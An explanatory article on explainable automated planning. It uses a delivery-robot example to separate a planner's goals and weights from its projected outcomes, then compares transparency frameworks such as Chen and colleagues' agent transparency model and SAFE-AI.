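# Explaining an automated planner's goals and its projected plans to users

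## What a planner is given and what it returns

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, the available actions and the desired goals, and works out which actions to take. Engineers have applied planners to spacecraft control, planetary rovers, logistics and manufacturing. People who depend on these plans often get a long list of actions without reasons. Researchers in explainable planning look for ways to tell them the planner's goals, what is predicted to happen, and how the goals led to that prediction.

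### The parts of a planning problem

Many planners read their tasks in a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) introduces the notation with a small example about two vehicles. In the starting state, which lists every fact that holds at the outset, a truck is in Rome with half a tank of fuel, a car is in Paris with a full tank, and each vehicle can use certain roads. The only action is driving. Its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the planner can use it, are that the vehicle is at the place of departure, a road leads to the destination and there is fuel in the tank. Its effects, the facts it changes, are that the vehicle is now at the destination and its fuel has dropped by one level. The goal condition, which must be true at the end of any plan that solves the task, is that the truck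 is in Paris and the car is in Rome.

Three drives solve this. The truck goes straight to Paris, and the car goes to Berlin and then on to Rome. The truck cannot go via Berlin, because the first leg would empty its tank and the precondition for the second leg would fail. The planner also predicts every state along the way by applying the effects one after another, and this prediction is its projection. In this projection both vehicles arrive with empty tanks, which is not part of the goal condition.

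The planner's model consists of the starting state, the actions and their effects. Fox and Long follow McDermott's maxim, "physics, not advice", which means that the model describes how the world behaves and gives no hints about how to search for a plan. A separate program can therefore check a plan against the model, however the plan was produced. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used such a checker to compare language models with conventional planners on 360 newly written tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the strongest conventional planner solved 234.

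Usually many plans satisfy the goal condition, and some are better than others. The objective function scores them, for example by fuel burned or time taken. PDDL2.1 added a way to write this function down, called a plan metric. Fox and Long note that the same start and goal condition can yield entirely different best plans under different metrics. They also note that a planner may ignore the metric while it searches and only use it to score the plan afterwards. This shortcut is practical but can produce poor plans, so the plan returned is not guaranteed to be the best one by that metric.

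*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) expresses this formally. Let $S$ be the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions. A transition function $\delta$ takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost. A plan $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state $I$ to a goal state $G$, and its cost $c(\pi)$ is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan from $I$ to $G$ has a lower cost.

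### Adding chance

In the vehicle example, a drive always ends where it should. A robot in a busy corridor may bump into something or find a door shut, and a model of its task has to include such possibilities. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, P, C \rangle$. $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions as before. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking $a$ in $s$.

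Because nobody can know in advance which states will come up, the planner returns a policy instead of a fixed list of actions. A policy is a rule $\pi$ that gives an action $\pi(s)$ for every state $s$. The planner's projections become expected values, which are averages over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a trip has a 10 per cent chance of one collision and no chance of more, its expected number of collisions is 0.1, even though any actual trip has either no collisions or one.

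Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, work with a robot of this kind. It has to reach a place in a building quickly, without hitting obstacles and without intruding on people in private areas. It can drive at full or half speed, and at full speed each stretch with obstacles carries some probability of a collision. They call each of these concerns a quality attribute and combine them in a weighted sum:

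$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i \, QA_i(s,a)$$

$QA_i(s,a)$ is the average amount of attribute $i$, such as seconds or expected collisions, that the model predicts from taking action $a$ once in state $s$. The weight $k_i$, always greater than zero, is the cost of one unit of that attribute, which puts different attributes on one scale. If a minute has a cost of 1 and a collision has a cost of 20, the planner will accept up to twenty extra minutes to avoid one expected collision.

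A user will rarely care about one step, though. The projected total for attribute $i$, from state $s$ to the end of the task under policy $\pi$, is

$$J_i^{\pi}(s) = QA_i(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \, J_i^{\pi}(s')$$

The first term is what the next step adds. The second term takes each state $s'$ that the step might lead to, finds the total still to come from there, and averages those totals by probability. At the goal nothing more is to come, so $J_i$ is zero there and the planner can work backwards. (For tasks that never end, Sukkerd and colleagues use a long-run average per step instead.)

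Expectation is linear, so the expected total cost of the policy is $\sum_i k_i J_i^{\pi}(s)$. This makes a plan easier to explain, because the number that the planner minimised can be split into one term for each attribute. In each term, the weight $k_i$ comes from the objective function and $J_i^{\pi}(s)$ is a prediction from the model.

### A delivery robot with three routes

This invented example is modeled on the robot above. A delivery robot's goal condition is that a parcel is in an office at the far end of a building. Three routes lead to the office. The weights are 1 per minute, 20 per expected collision and 2 per private room crossed.

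| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private rooms crossed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 |
| B | 14 | 0.1 | 1 | 14 + 2 + 2 = 18 |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 20 + 2 + 0 = 22 |

B has the lowest total, so the planner picks B.

Each entry under minutes, collisions and rooms is a value of $J_i$ at the robot's starting point. Route B's 14 minutes could arise if the robot drives for 5 minutes to a door that is open with probability 0.75. It then needs 8 more minutes if the door is open, or 12 if the door is closed and it has to go around. The projected time is $5 + 0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 12 = 14$ minutes, although any real trip takes either 13 or 17.

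Counting private rooms is a rough measure of how much the robot disturbs people, which has no standard unit. A designer can assign penalty points to intrusive behaviour for the planner to minimise, but the total would mean little to a user. Sukkerd and colleagues, who face the same problem, therefore report how many places the robot passes through at each degree of intrusiveness.

The example also supports Fox and Long's remark about metrics. The robot would take A if the objective function counted only minutes, and C if it counted only private rooms. B scores best under these particular weights and predictions, and an error in either could make it the wrong choice.

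### Who needs an explanation

The person who sets the robot's task has to decide whether the goals are right, such as whether the parcel has to reach that office and whether one collision is as bad as a twenty-minute delay. Few people have put numbers on such trade-offs. If somebody else, such as the manufacturer, set the weights, the person has to find out what they are before judging them. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview, Baier, Keane and colleagues observe that objectives take many forms, including goal states, reward functions (objective functions that the planner maximises) and requirements on the path taken as well as its end. They think explaining the objective to an end user may be a hard problem on its own.

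An operator who approves plans has a narrower decision to make. If the planner proposes route B, the operator can approve it, change it or refuse it. Knowing the weights helps, but so does knowing what the planner predicted, because the operator may have heard that the corridor on route B is full of boxes this morning. Job titles vary between authors. Scholtz and Bahrami, in *Human-Robot Interaction*, use "operator" for someone who steers or reprograms one robot and "supervisor" for someone who watches over several and steps in when needed. They expect supervisors to need awareness of the area, of changing conditions and of progress on the task.

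A bystander who did not ask for the delivery, such as someone in the private room on route B, has to decide whether to carry on, hold the door or get out of the way. For that, knowing what the robot will do in the next few seconds is far more useful than knowing the cost of a collision. Scholtz and Bahrami stress that bystanders have no training and must learn how the robot behaves by watching it. They gave 20 students ten minutes each with a robot dog, which responded partly at random for half of them. Those students were reluctant to call the behaviour random, and a number of participants blamed themselves for not working it out. The trial had only five people in each of four conditions, so it tested the method more than any hypothesis, and the dog was a toy with set responses. Still, it suggests that people may keep looking for a pattern in a machine's behaviour when there is none.

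When the robot does something odd, engineers have to decide whether to correct the model, the weights or the search program, which may be jobs for different people. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the domain designer, who supplies the model, from the algorithm designer, who writes the planner, and note that in most real applications neither needs the other's expertise. Details of the search are useful to the algorithm designer. In their view, end users mostly care about explanations in terms of the model, which hold however the planner found its plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that a domain designer can use explanations before deployment to check that the system has the properties it should.

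This concern with non-specialists dates back to at least 2003, when Scholtz, in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, complained that robotics experts had built most interfaces for other robotics experts, and called for designs usable by people who know the job but not the robot. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard that grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For bystanders, the scale starts with a machine that identifies itself as a machine. For users, a higher grade might mean that a care robot can answer "what would you do if I fell down?", which is a request for a projection.

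### Reading a plan and knowing why the planner chose it

In their position paper *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) distinguish two kinds of help. One makes the plan readable, by putting the planner's output into ordinary language, building a better display or describing how the steps depend on each other. The other explains why the planner made the decisions it did.

The main example from Fox and colleagues is a twelve-step plan for two rovers, in which Rover 0 takes a rock sample. A user might ask why Rover 0 takes it. The answer that Rover 0 has to send the rock data later is true, but anyone who has read the plan already knows that, and Fox and colleagues call it naive. They ran the planner again without that action. In the new plan Rover 1 did everything, and the duration rose from 53 to 63 time units. The longer duration is a reason to use Rover 0, but it doesn't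 explain why Rover 1 had to do all the work. After two more changes to the problem, they found the explanation in the model. Rover 0 cannot reach the soil site, and only Rover 1 has a camera suited to the picture, so taking the rock sample is the only useful job Rover 0 can do.

Comparing 53 with 63 assumes that duration is what matters. A plan can take longer than another but have a lower total cost, so the answer to "why is this better?" depends on the metric, and the user may have a different metric in mind than the planner uses. Fox and colleagues treat this as a practical problem. When they wrote, several planners for tasks with time and numbers could minimise duration, but almost none could minimise anything else, such as total cost.

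Making a plan readable and explaining its choices overlap. Fox and colleagues treat describing the causal links between steps as part of making a plan readable, but they also say that an explanation of a choice must show causes. In a case from electricity supply, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand in the evening peak, hours later, would be too high to reconfigure the network. Pointing out that link makes the plan readable, and for most people it would also explain why the planner reversed the current.

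A readable account of the delivery robot's plan may not explain why the robot chose it. For route B, the account would give the turns, the one private room and the 14 minutes. The user might still ask why the robot does not take route A, which is four minutes faster. Answering that requires the weights and the predictions for both routes. Compared with A, B has 0.4 fewer expected collisions, which count for 8 in its favor, and one fewer private room, which counts for 2, but it takes four minutes longer, which counts for 4 against it.

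## How a planner's goals differ from the outcomes it predicts

Each total in the delivery robot's table combines weights with predicted outcomes. The weights are part of the planner's goals, along with the goal condition, which excludes plans that fail. Together they rank every possible plan for the task once its outcomes have been worked out, but they don't show which plan the robot will follow or how the trip will go. The predicted minutes, collisions and rooms for a route are a projection, which describes one plan and depends on the planner's model. It contains no information about anyone's preferences, so Route A has 0.5 expected collisions whether the penalty for a collision is 20 or zero.

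Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed shows whether a piece of information describes the planner's goals or its predictions. If the manufacturer doubles the collision weight, the prediction for route A is still 0.5 collisions. If someone clears the boxes out of the corridor and updates the model, that prediction falls and the weight stays the same. Either change can make the planner pick a different route, which is probably why goals and predictions are easy to confuse. A user's screen usually shows the projection for the chosen plan, so what the user sees depends on the weights, but only because they influenced the choice of plan.

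The same sentence can state a goal and a prediction. In Fox and Long's vehicle example, "the truck is in Paris" is both a goal condition and a prediction about the final state.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from the rewards it receives, also separate goals from predicted outcomes. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) write the expected total reward as a list of weights times a list of predicted feature totals, and point out that when only one list changes, only that one needs relearning. In one of their examples, the prices of a producer's goods vary while its production line stays stable. New prices require new weights, but the predictions of what a given policy will produce still hold. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the weights as feature preferences and the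 other list as predictions of accumulated features.

How cleanly a planner's goals separate from its predictions depends on the choice of attributes. Barreto and colleagues note that a designer can always make the whole reward a single feature with a weight of 1. The "prediction" is then the score itself, so goals and predictions are not separated at all. Barreto and colleagues also allow a weight to reflect how available something is as well as how desirable, which puts a fact about the world among the preferences. Preferences can also enter the predictions. If the robot's designer measures intrusion in penalty points, a number that looks like a forecast would include the judgement that a private room is three times as bad as a semi-private one.

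### Working out one from the other

Suppose a user sees the robot take route B and knows that each minute adds 1 to a route's penalty and each private room adds 2. If the unknown collision weight is $k$, the total penalties are $14 + 0.5k$ for A, $16 + 0.1k$ for B and $20 + 0.1k$ for C. B's penalty is always lower than C's, and it is lower than A's whenever $k$ is above 5. The user would see the same route and the same projection of 14 minutes, 0.1 collisions and one private room whether the weight was 6 or 600.

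If the room weight $r$ is unknown too, B is at least as good as the other routes whenever

$$r + 0.4k \geq 4 \quad \text{and} \quad r \leq 6$$

The first inequality comes from comparing B with A, and the second from comparing B with C. With a room weight of 5 and a collision weight near zero, the planner would still choose B, so the user can't even conclude that its objective function gives collisions much importance.

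*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) describes this set of weights for policies in general. Each comparison between the action a policy takes and an alternative gives one linear inequality, and the policy is optimal under exactly the weights that satisfy all of these inequalities. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour, and the paper repeats an older result of Ng and Russell that infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy.

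Some behaviour narrows the set of possible weights more than other behaviour. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six squares, some white and some grey, where grey squares are worse. One path they show is consistent with both colours having the same weight. A path from the top right corner, where the best policy avoids the grey square, would narrow the possible weights as much as seeing the entire policy.

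Someone who knows only that the robot's weights are 1, 20 and 2 can't work out its route either. If the other predictions stay the same, route A is better than B when the expected number of collisions on A is below 0.2 and worse when it is above 0.2, and that number depends on the boxes in the corridor. The weights also don't give the length of the trip, which is 10 minutes on A and 14 on B. Even someone who knows the robot will take B needs the model's probability for the door on that route to calculate the 14 minutes.

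### Two faults behind the same route

Suppose the user's own weights are 1, 20 and 2, and the robot takes A, the worst of the three routes by those weights. At least two faults could cause this.

| Weights and predictions | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's weights, correct predictions | 24 | 18 | 22 |
| Weights of 1, 5 and 1, correct predictions | 14.5 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
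| The user's weights, a false prediction of 0.1 collisions on A | 16 | 18 | 22 |

If the weights are wrong, displaying them exposes the fault, because the user sees a 5 where there should be a 20. Displaying the projection for A wouldn't show any error, since all its numbers are correct. A careful user could still work out that A costs 24 by their own weights, but would also have to know that a route costing 18 exists. (People often miss this kind of mismatch when they see only a route and its predicted outcomes, as Sukkerd and colleagues found.)

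If the prediction is wrong but the weights match the user's own, the user can't find the error by looking at the weights. They can find it in the projection, but only if they know the corridor well enough to doubt that A has 0.1 expected collisions. Users have to check the weights against their preferences and the projection against their knowledge of the building.

Confusing a wrong prediction with a wrong weight leads to a bad repair. A user who sees the robot collide repeatedly along A will probably want to raise the collision weight. This does nothing while the prediction is wrong, because the model predicts 0.1 collisions for both A and B, so any collision weight adds the same amount to each total. Raising the room weight to 5 changes the totals to 22, 21 and 22, which moves the robot to B. But the robot will then make long detours around private rooms elsewhere in the building, and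 the model's collision prediction for A will still be wrong.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, compared a well-trained blackjack program with one trained on a small, fixed stock of past experience. The poorly trained program stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Yau and colleagues could see this error because they had recorded the program's predictions during training. Someone watching only its play could easily mistake the error for caution and conclude that the designers had set a heavy penalty for losing.

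*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) describes the same structure in psychological terms. It treats an agent's intention as the product of its beliefs and desires, and calls the agent explicable if a user correctly understands the intention. This is a weak test, because a user can correctly say that the robot means to take route A and still blame the weights when the prediction is at fault. The paper also has a stricter condition, that the user's model of how the intention comes about must match the agent's, and this user would fail it.

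### A plan that may not be the best

Both explanations of route A assumed that the planner returned the plan with the lowest total, but it often can't guarantee this in large tasks. A plan that isn't optimal is usually called satisficing, as in *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023). Many planners that produce satisficing plans are "anytime" planners, which keep looking for better plans until their time is up. In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, Keyder and Geffner (2014) judged several of these by the best plan each had found after 30 minutes.

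In a much bigger building, the robot's planner might run out of time before it finds B and return A, with a total of 24. The user would see the right weights and correct predictions, but neither would show that A is a poor choice. A comparison with B would show this, and a notice that the planner hasn't proved its plan optimal would at least warn the user. The inequalities above would also no longer apply, since they assume that the planner compared the routes and chose the best.

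Learned policies have the same problem. Jenner and Gleave's *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) discusses checking a reward function by training a policy on it and having people judge the policy's behaviour. If the policy does badly, it is unclear whether the reward function or the training is at fault.

### One number for everything

Many planners report a single total cost. Users can't infer a planner's goals or its predicted outcomes from this number, because many combinations of weights and outcomes give the same total. For example, an 18-minute trip with no collisions and no private rooms would have the same total as route B.

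Yau and colleagues prove a version of this for reinforcement learning, where programs often store only the total reward they expect after taking each action. In their counterexample, a program starts at a fork where both branches lead to a best final reward of 2. The stored total is therefore 2 for each branch, and nobody can tell from the value of the starting point which branch the program will follow. The proof needs a task with more than one optimal policy, but they conclude more broadly that nobody can reliably recover the expected future from the totals afterwards.

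Their remedy is to keep a second record during learning. Whenever the program updates the expected reward for an action, it also updates a table $\mathbf{H}$ of how often it expects to visit each later combination of state and action. Multiplying each entry by the reward $\mathbf{R}$ for that combination, and adding up, gives back the stored number $Q$:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \cdot \mathbf{R} = Q(s,a)$$

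If the program stores everything in tables that start at zero, the equation holds exactly. It isn't guaranteed to hold for neural networks, which start from random values, but Yau and colleagues report that the method still works well with them.

A planner with an explicit model doesn't need the second record, because it can calculate each $J_i$ from the finished plan. Sukkerd and colleagues note that the calculation can be done during planning or afterwards. Designers who show users only the total therefore omit information they could have included.

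### Predicted effects that have no weight

Suppose a planner chooses route B and predicts that noise from the route will disturb a lecture, but its objective function gives no weight to noise. The disturbance is a predicted outcome of the plan, not one of the planner's goals. The planner would still choose B if the lecture hall were empty.

Users can easily miss such an effect. Sukkerd and colleagues explain plans through the attributes in the objective function, all of which have weights above zero, so an explanation of this kind would leave out the noise. To find the problem, a user would have to notice that noise is missing from the list of weights, or see a projection that includes effects the planner ignores.

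Whether the robot intended the disturbance is a separate question, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for it. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's main example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, but the patient dies. Guaranteeing that the patient would also die without surgery wouldn't make withholding surgery as good a choice as operating, so the surgeon didn't intend the death. By the same test, the delivery robot didn't intend to disturb the lecture, because guaranteeing that route C also disturbs it wouldn't make C as good as B.

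The test counts some outcomes as intended even though they are not among the goals, such as getting through the door on route B, because anything useful for reaching an intended outcome is also intended. Intended outcomes are therefore only some of the projected outcomes, and identifying them requires the goals. The definition follows what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that were almost certain, so the lecturer might still have a complaint under that standard.

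Effects that are missing from the model appear in neither the goals nor the projection. If the model has no entry for wet floors, the projection won't include skidding, even if the planner displays all of it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein consider incomplete models inevitable for systems that work outside controlled settings (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, 2022). Baier and colleagues list as an open question how a system should account for events its model didn't capture.

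### Rules for the whole trip

A goal can restrict what happens throughout a plan, as well as how it ends. For example, it can require that the robot never enter the server room. PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, lets designers write such rules. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies a simple kind, a condition that must be false throughout the plan.

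These rules describe a course of events, as projections do, but a rule restricts every plan the planner may consider, while a projection describes only one. A projection for route B may well show that the robot stays out of the server room. A robot without the rule would have the same projection if its best route happened to go elsewhere, but it might drive through the server room tomorrow.

The planner can also avoid more than the rule forbids. One technique from Steinmetz et al. learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, so that the planner can rule them out early. If a one-way corridor leads only to the server room, the robot will stay out of the corridor as well. The rule covers only the server room, and the robot avoids the corridor because the model includes no other way out of it, but a user watching the robot might conclude that there is a rule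 about the corridor. If someone built a second exit, the robot might start using the corridor with no change in its goals.

### Goals that the planner gives up

A soft goal is something the user would like but doesn't require. Suppose the robot's user would also like it to pick up some outgoing mail, which is worth 3 points on the scale where each minute subtracts 1. If the pickup adds five minutes to every route, the planner will skip it. Collecting the mail is still a goal, but the planner predicts that the mail will stay where it is. The goal and the prediction are consistent, but a user who infers the goals from the prediction will conclude that nobody wanted the mail collected.

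Soft goals also show that the line between goals and costs depends partly on how the designer writes the task down. Keyder and Geffner score a plan by its utility $u(\pi)$, the combined value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost. They then rewrite the task so that it has no soft goals at all. Each soft goal $p$ becomes a new required goal, which the planner can satisfy in two ways at the end of the plan. It can "collect" the goal for free if $p$ is true, or "forgo" it if $p$ is false, at a cost equal to the value of $p$. The rewritten plan $\pi'$ then costs

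$$c(\pi') = \sum_p u(p) - u(\pi)$$

The sum is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest utility in the original task has the lowest cost in the rewritten one. For the robot, skipping the mail on route B costs $18 + 3 = 21$ and fetching it costs $18 + 5 = 23$.

Engineers have a practical reason to rewrite soft goals as required ones. In a comparison on 180 competition tasks, Keyder and Geffner found that the best ordinary planner solved 78 of the rewritten tasks optimally, while the best planner built for soft goals solved 71 of the originals. But the rewritten version can mislead users, because every valid plan satisfies all of its required goals, including the one that stands for the mail. A display that copied its list of goals from this file could report that the robot will achieve everything, even if the plan leaves the mail in its tray. To avoid this, the display has to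 present "forgo" as a goal that the planner gave up.

### Objective functions that differ only on paper

Suppose a designer adds the change in the robot's distance from the office, in metres, to the cost of each step. All three routes start 60 metres away and end at the office, so these changes add up to −60 on each. The totals for A, B and C change from 24, 18 and 22 to −36, −42 and −38, and their ranking stays the same.

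This is a simple case of what Jenner and Gleave call potential shaping. Its general form, for a reward $r$ that depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, is

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, as the distance did above, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Neither this change nor multiplying all rewards by the same positive number affects the ranking of policies in any environment. It therefore makes sense to treat reward functions that differ only in these ways as the same goals, and a display can use whichever is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave caution that the extra term can make a policy easier or harder to learn, so two functions that are equivalent in theory may still produce different behaviour in practice.

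The planner chooses route B with a collision weight of either 6 or 600, but the order of the other two routes changes. With a weight of 6, the totals for routes A, B and C are 17, 16.6 and 20.6, so A is second-best. With a weight of 600, they are 314, 76 and 80, so C is second-best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes reward functions that have the same optimal policies from those that put all policies in the same order. Reward functions that order all policies the same way must have the same optimal policies, but those with the same optimal policies can order the remaining policies differently.

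### Whether outcomes are enough

A user might fairly object that they don't need to know the planner's weights. Given the projections for all three routes, the user can apply their own weights, get 24, 18 and 22, and pick B without learning the planner's. The person in the private room needs them even less. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) gives this objection some support by reporting that describing trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through, makes its behaviour more predictable. It also cites psychological work on people's preference for explanations in terms of goals and desires, but that preference may not mean they need such explanations.

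The objection seems right when a user makes a single choice among a few routes that are all on the screen. But most tasks have far too many plans to display, so the planner's weights help decide which ones the user sees. The objection also doesn't account for people using a planner more than once.

Suppose the corridor on route B closes for repairs. The robot will switch to A if its collision weight is between 5 and 15, and to C if the weight is above 15. A user whose own weight is 20 would want C. But even after a month of trips along B with satisfactory outcomes, that user would have no way to tell whether the robot was about to choose A, with five times as many expected collisions.

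*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. If someone had put a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo would have climbed it or knocked it down, but a wall would stop iron filings from reaching a magnet. An observer who knows what Romeo wants can predict what he will do about a new wall much better than one who has only a record of his earlier walks to Juliet's house.

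*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) considers a program that has watched an expert and must act in a new environment or under new constraints. Even if the program knows the expert's policy exactly, many reward functions fit that policy, and they can lead to different policies in the new setting. Methods that pick one of these functions arbitrarily often fail to carry the behaviour over. Planning for the worst of them can be too conservative, so Lazzati and Metelli use a kind of average. A user who has only watched the robot faces much the same problem, and will probably pick one explanation without noticing that there are others.

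*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers rewards that depend only on the state, with a fixed reward function added to the reward for each new task. It proves that unless two such fixed functions differ by the same constant in every state, their optimal policies differ for some combination of environment and task. The proof constructs that task specially, so it doesn't show that users will often encounter one. However, the repairs on route B are an ordinary event, and they are enough to distinguish a weight of 6 from a weight of 20.

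The reply to the objection is also limited, because a user who learns that the collision weight is 6 can't conclude that the robot will switch to A without knowing what the model predicts for A and C.

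## Where explanation frameworks place goals and projections

A user needs both the planner's weights and its predictions to work out what the delivery robot will do when route B closes. Several frameworks list the information an automated system should give people, and they generally include goals and predicted outcomes. They differ on whether a goal is basic information or part of an explanation, and on what a prediction should cover. Much of their structure comes from research on how people keep track of a changing situation.

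### Endsley's three levels

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. The idea first attracted attention in aviation, as pilots had to keep track of increasingly automated cockpits. A widely used 1995 definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. An operator who notices boxes in the corridor on route B has reached the first level. Realising that the robot will have to squeeze past them is the second, and expecting a collision or a late delivery is the third.

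In this definition, a person does the projecting. A planner's projection comes from its model and can differ from the person's. For example, if the model doesn't include the boxes, an operator who has seen them should expect more than 0.1 collisions on route B.

The definition doesn't mention the goals of an automated system. A planner's goal could be one more element to perceive or part of what the robot's movements mean. Frameworks that build on Endsley's levels differ on which it is.

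### The agent transparency model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the three levels to list what an interface should show about a robot or planning program. It cites earlier studies in which operators doubted automated systems because they couldn't understand the systems' state or reasons. At level 1, the interface shows the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the system's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds projected outcomes, the chances of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these projections.

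Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues regard theirs as different aspects of transparency that a designer can supply separately. Their example is an operator in a hurry, who may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. For the delivery robot, that could be "route B, 14 minutes, 0.1 expected collisions". An operator who approves the plan on this basis trusts that the planner compared the routes using sensible weights.

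Chen and colleagues also describe displays for each level. One level 1 display draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it. At level 2, a map can show vehicles that would arrive sooner as larger icons and use opacity to show how well each one suits the task, so the operator can see why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle. Another level 2 display shows the fuel supply as blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. The line marks a constraint, but the number of blocks a new plan would use is a prediction, so even this display combines reasons with projections.

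*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) revises the model for teams of people and machines. The levels remain independent as items to display, but the revision adds loops that show how the machine's goals and actions, its reasoning, and its projections affect each other. In the paper's example, a vehicle can travel to a tree or to a sign. Once it selects a plan for reaching the tree, it projects that it will arrive there and not at the sign. An obstruction on the way changes the projection, and the vehicle plans again if its progress doesn't match the original goal.

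The revision puts goals and actions in a single component, which makes it awkward to describe the common case in which the delivery robot finds a corridor blocked and changes its route but keeps its goals. More usefully, the revision adds that people also share their goals, reasoning and projections with the machine. If a display shows that a plan respects three constraints, an operator who knows that one no longer matters can tell the planner to ignore it.

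### SAFE-AI

Sanneman and Shah (2022) propose another arrangement in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. Their framework applies to image classifiers as well as planners and robots, and it starts from what a particular person needs to know. Level 1 covers "what" questions about a system's inputs and decisions, and Level 2 covers "why" questions. Level 3 covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change to produce a different result.

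Sanneman and Shah move goals from level 1 to level 2 because goals can explain an agent's current actions. They also widen level 3 to include counterfactuals, or situations that differ from the actual one, and describe two ways of reasoning about them. Forward simulation predicts what a change would lead to. For example, if a user forbids the robot to cross private rooms, it will take route C, the only route that avoids them. Backward reasoning finds the change needed to get a desired result. If the user wants the robot to take route A and the other numbers stay the same, the collision weight has to fall below 5.

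A level 2 explanation may not give the user enough information to answer such questions, because it concerns one decision and often compares it with only one alternative. In Sanneman and Shah's example of a planetary rover, a very skilled engineer might work out level 3 information from level 2 information, but the calculations are often too complex to do by hand or in the time available. A user who can see all three of the delivery robot's routes can find the threshold of 5 with a little algebra, but in a building with thousands of possible routes, the planner would have to calculate it.

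The two schemes sort the delivery robot's information as follows.

| Information | Chen and colleagues | Sanneman and Shah |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's position and the boxes it has detected | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| The parcel must reach the office | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Route B, awaiting approval | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| The rest of route B, while the robot is driving | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| The weights 1, 20 and 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
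| Why the planner chose B over A | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| 14 minutes, 0.1 expected collisions, one private room | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| The robot would take C if B closed | Not listed | Level 3 |

Chen and colleagues include trade-offs between alternatives at level 2, so the weights seem to belong there. Sanneman and Shah explicitly list costs and rewards at that level.

### Displaying a goal or giving it as a reason

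There is a practical case for treating a goal as basic information. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that accompanies soldiers and displays its progress through the mission's goals. If the robot is doing what the soldier intended, the soldier only has to monitor it, and if it isn't, the soldier can quickly see the discrepancy. Similarly, if someone had given the delivery robot the wrong office, the user would need to see its destination, and the reasons for its route wouldn't help.

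Sanneman and Shah's choice makes sense when someone asks why the robot is in the corridor at all, since it is there to get the parcel to the office. But all three routes deliver the parcel, so the goal condition can't explain why the planner chose B over A. Explaining that choice requires the weights and the predictions for both routes. Both schemes seem to put the weights at level 2, so they differ much more on the goal condition than on the objective function.

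The information can also be divided by timing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI systems, distinguishes display transparency, which gives people a real-time understanding of what a system is doing, from explainability, which covers the logic behind its actions or recommendations in retrospect. The review finds that researchers generally agree people need to see a system's purpose or goals, its plans and its progress. Long explanations usually have to wait until people have time for them, such as before a decision or in a review afterwards.

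On this view, the delivery robot's screen should show its destination throughout the trip, and the destination can also be part of a later explanation. This seems better than assigning the goal to one level, because the same sentence can serve both purposes. Researchers still disagree about how much to show in real time. According to the National Academies, some think real-time displays will matter more as systems learn and change, because users' understanding of them will go out of date. Others expect people in demanding military settings to be too busy for such displays, and would rely on training, briefings and debriefings.

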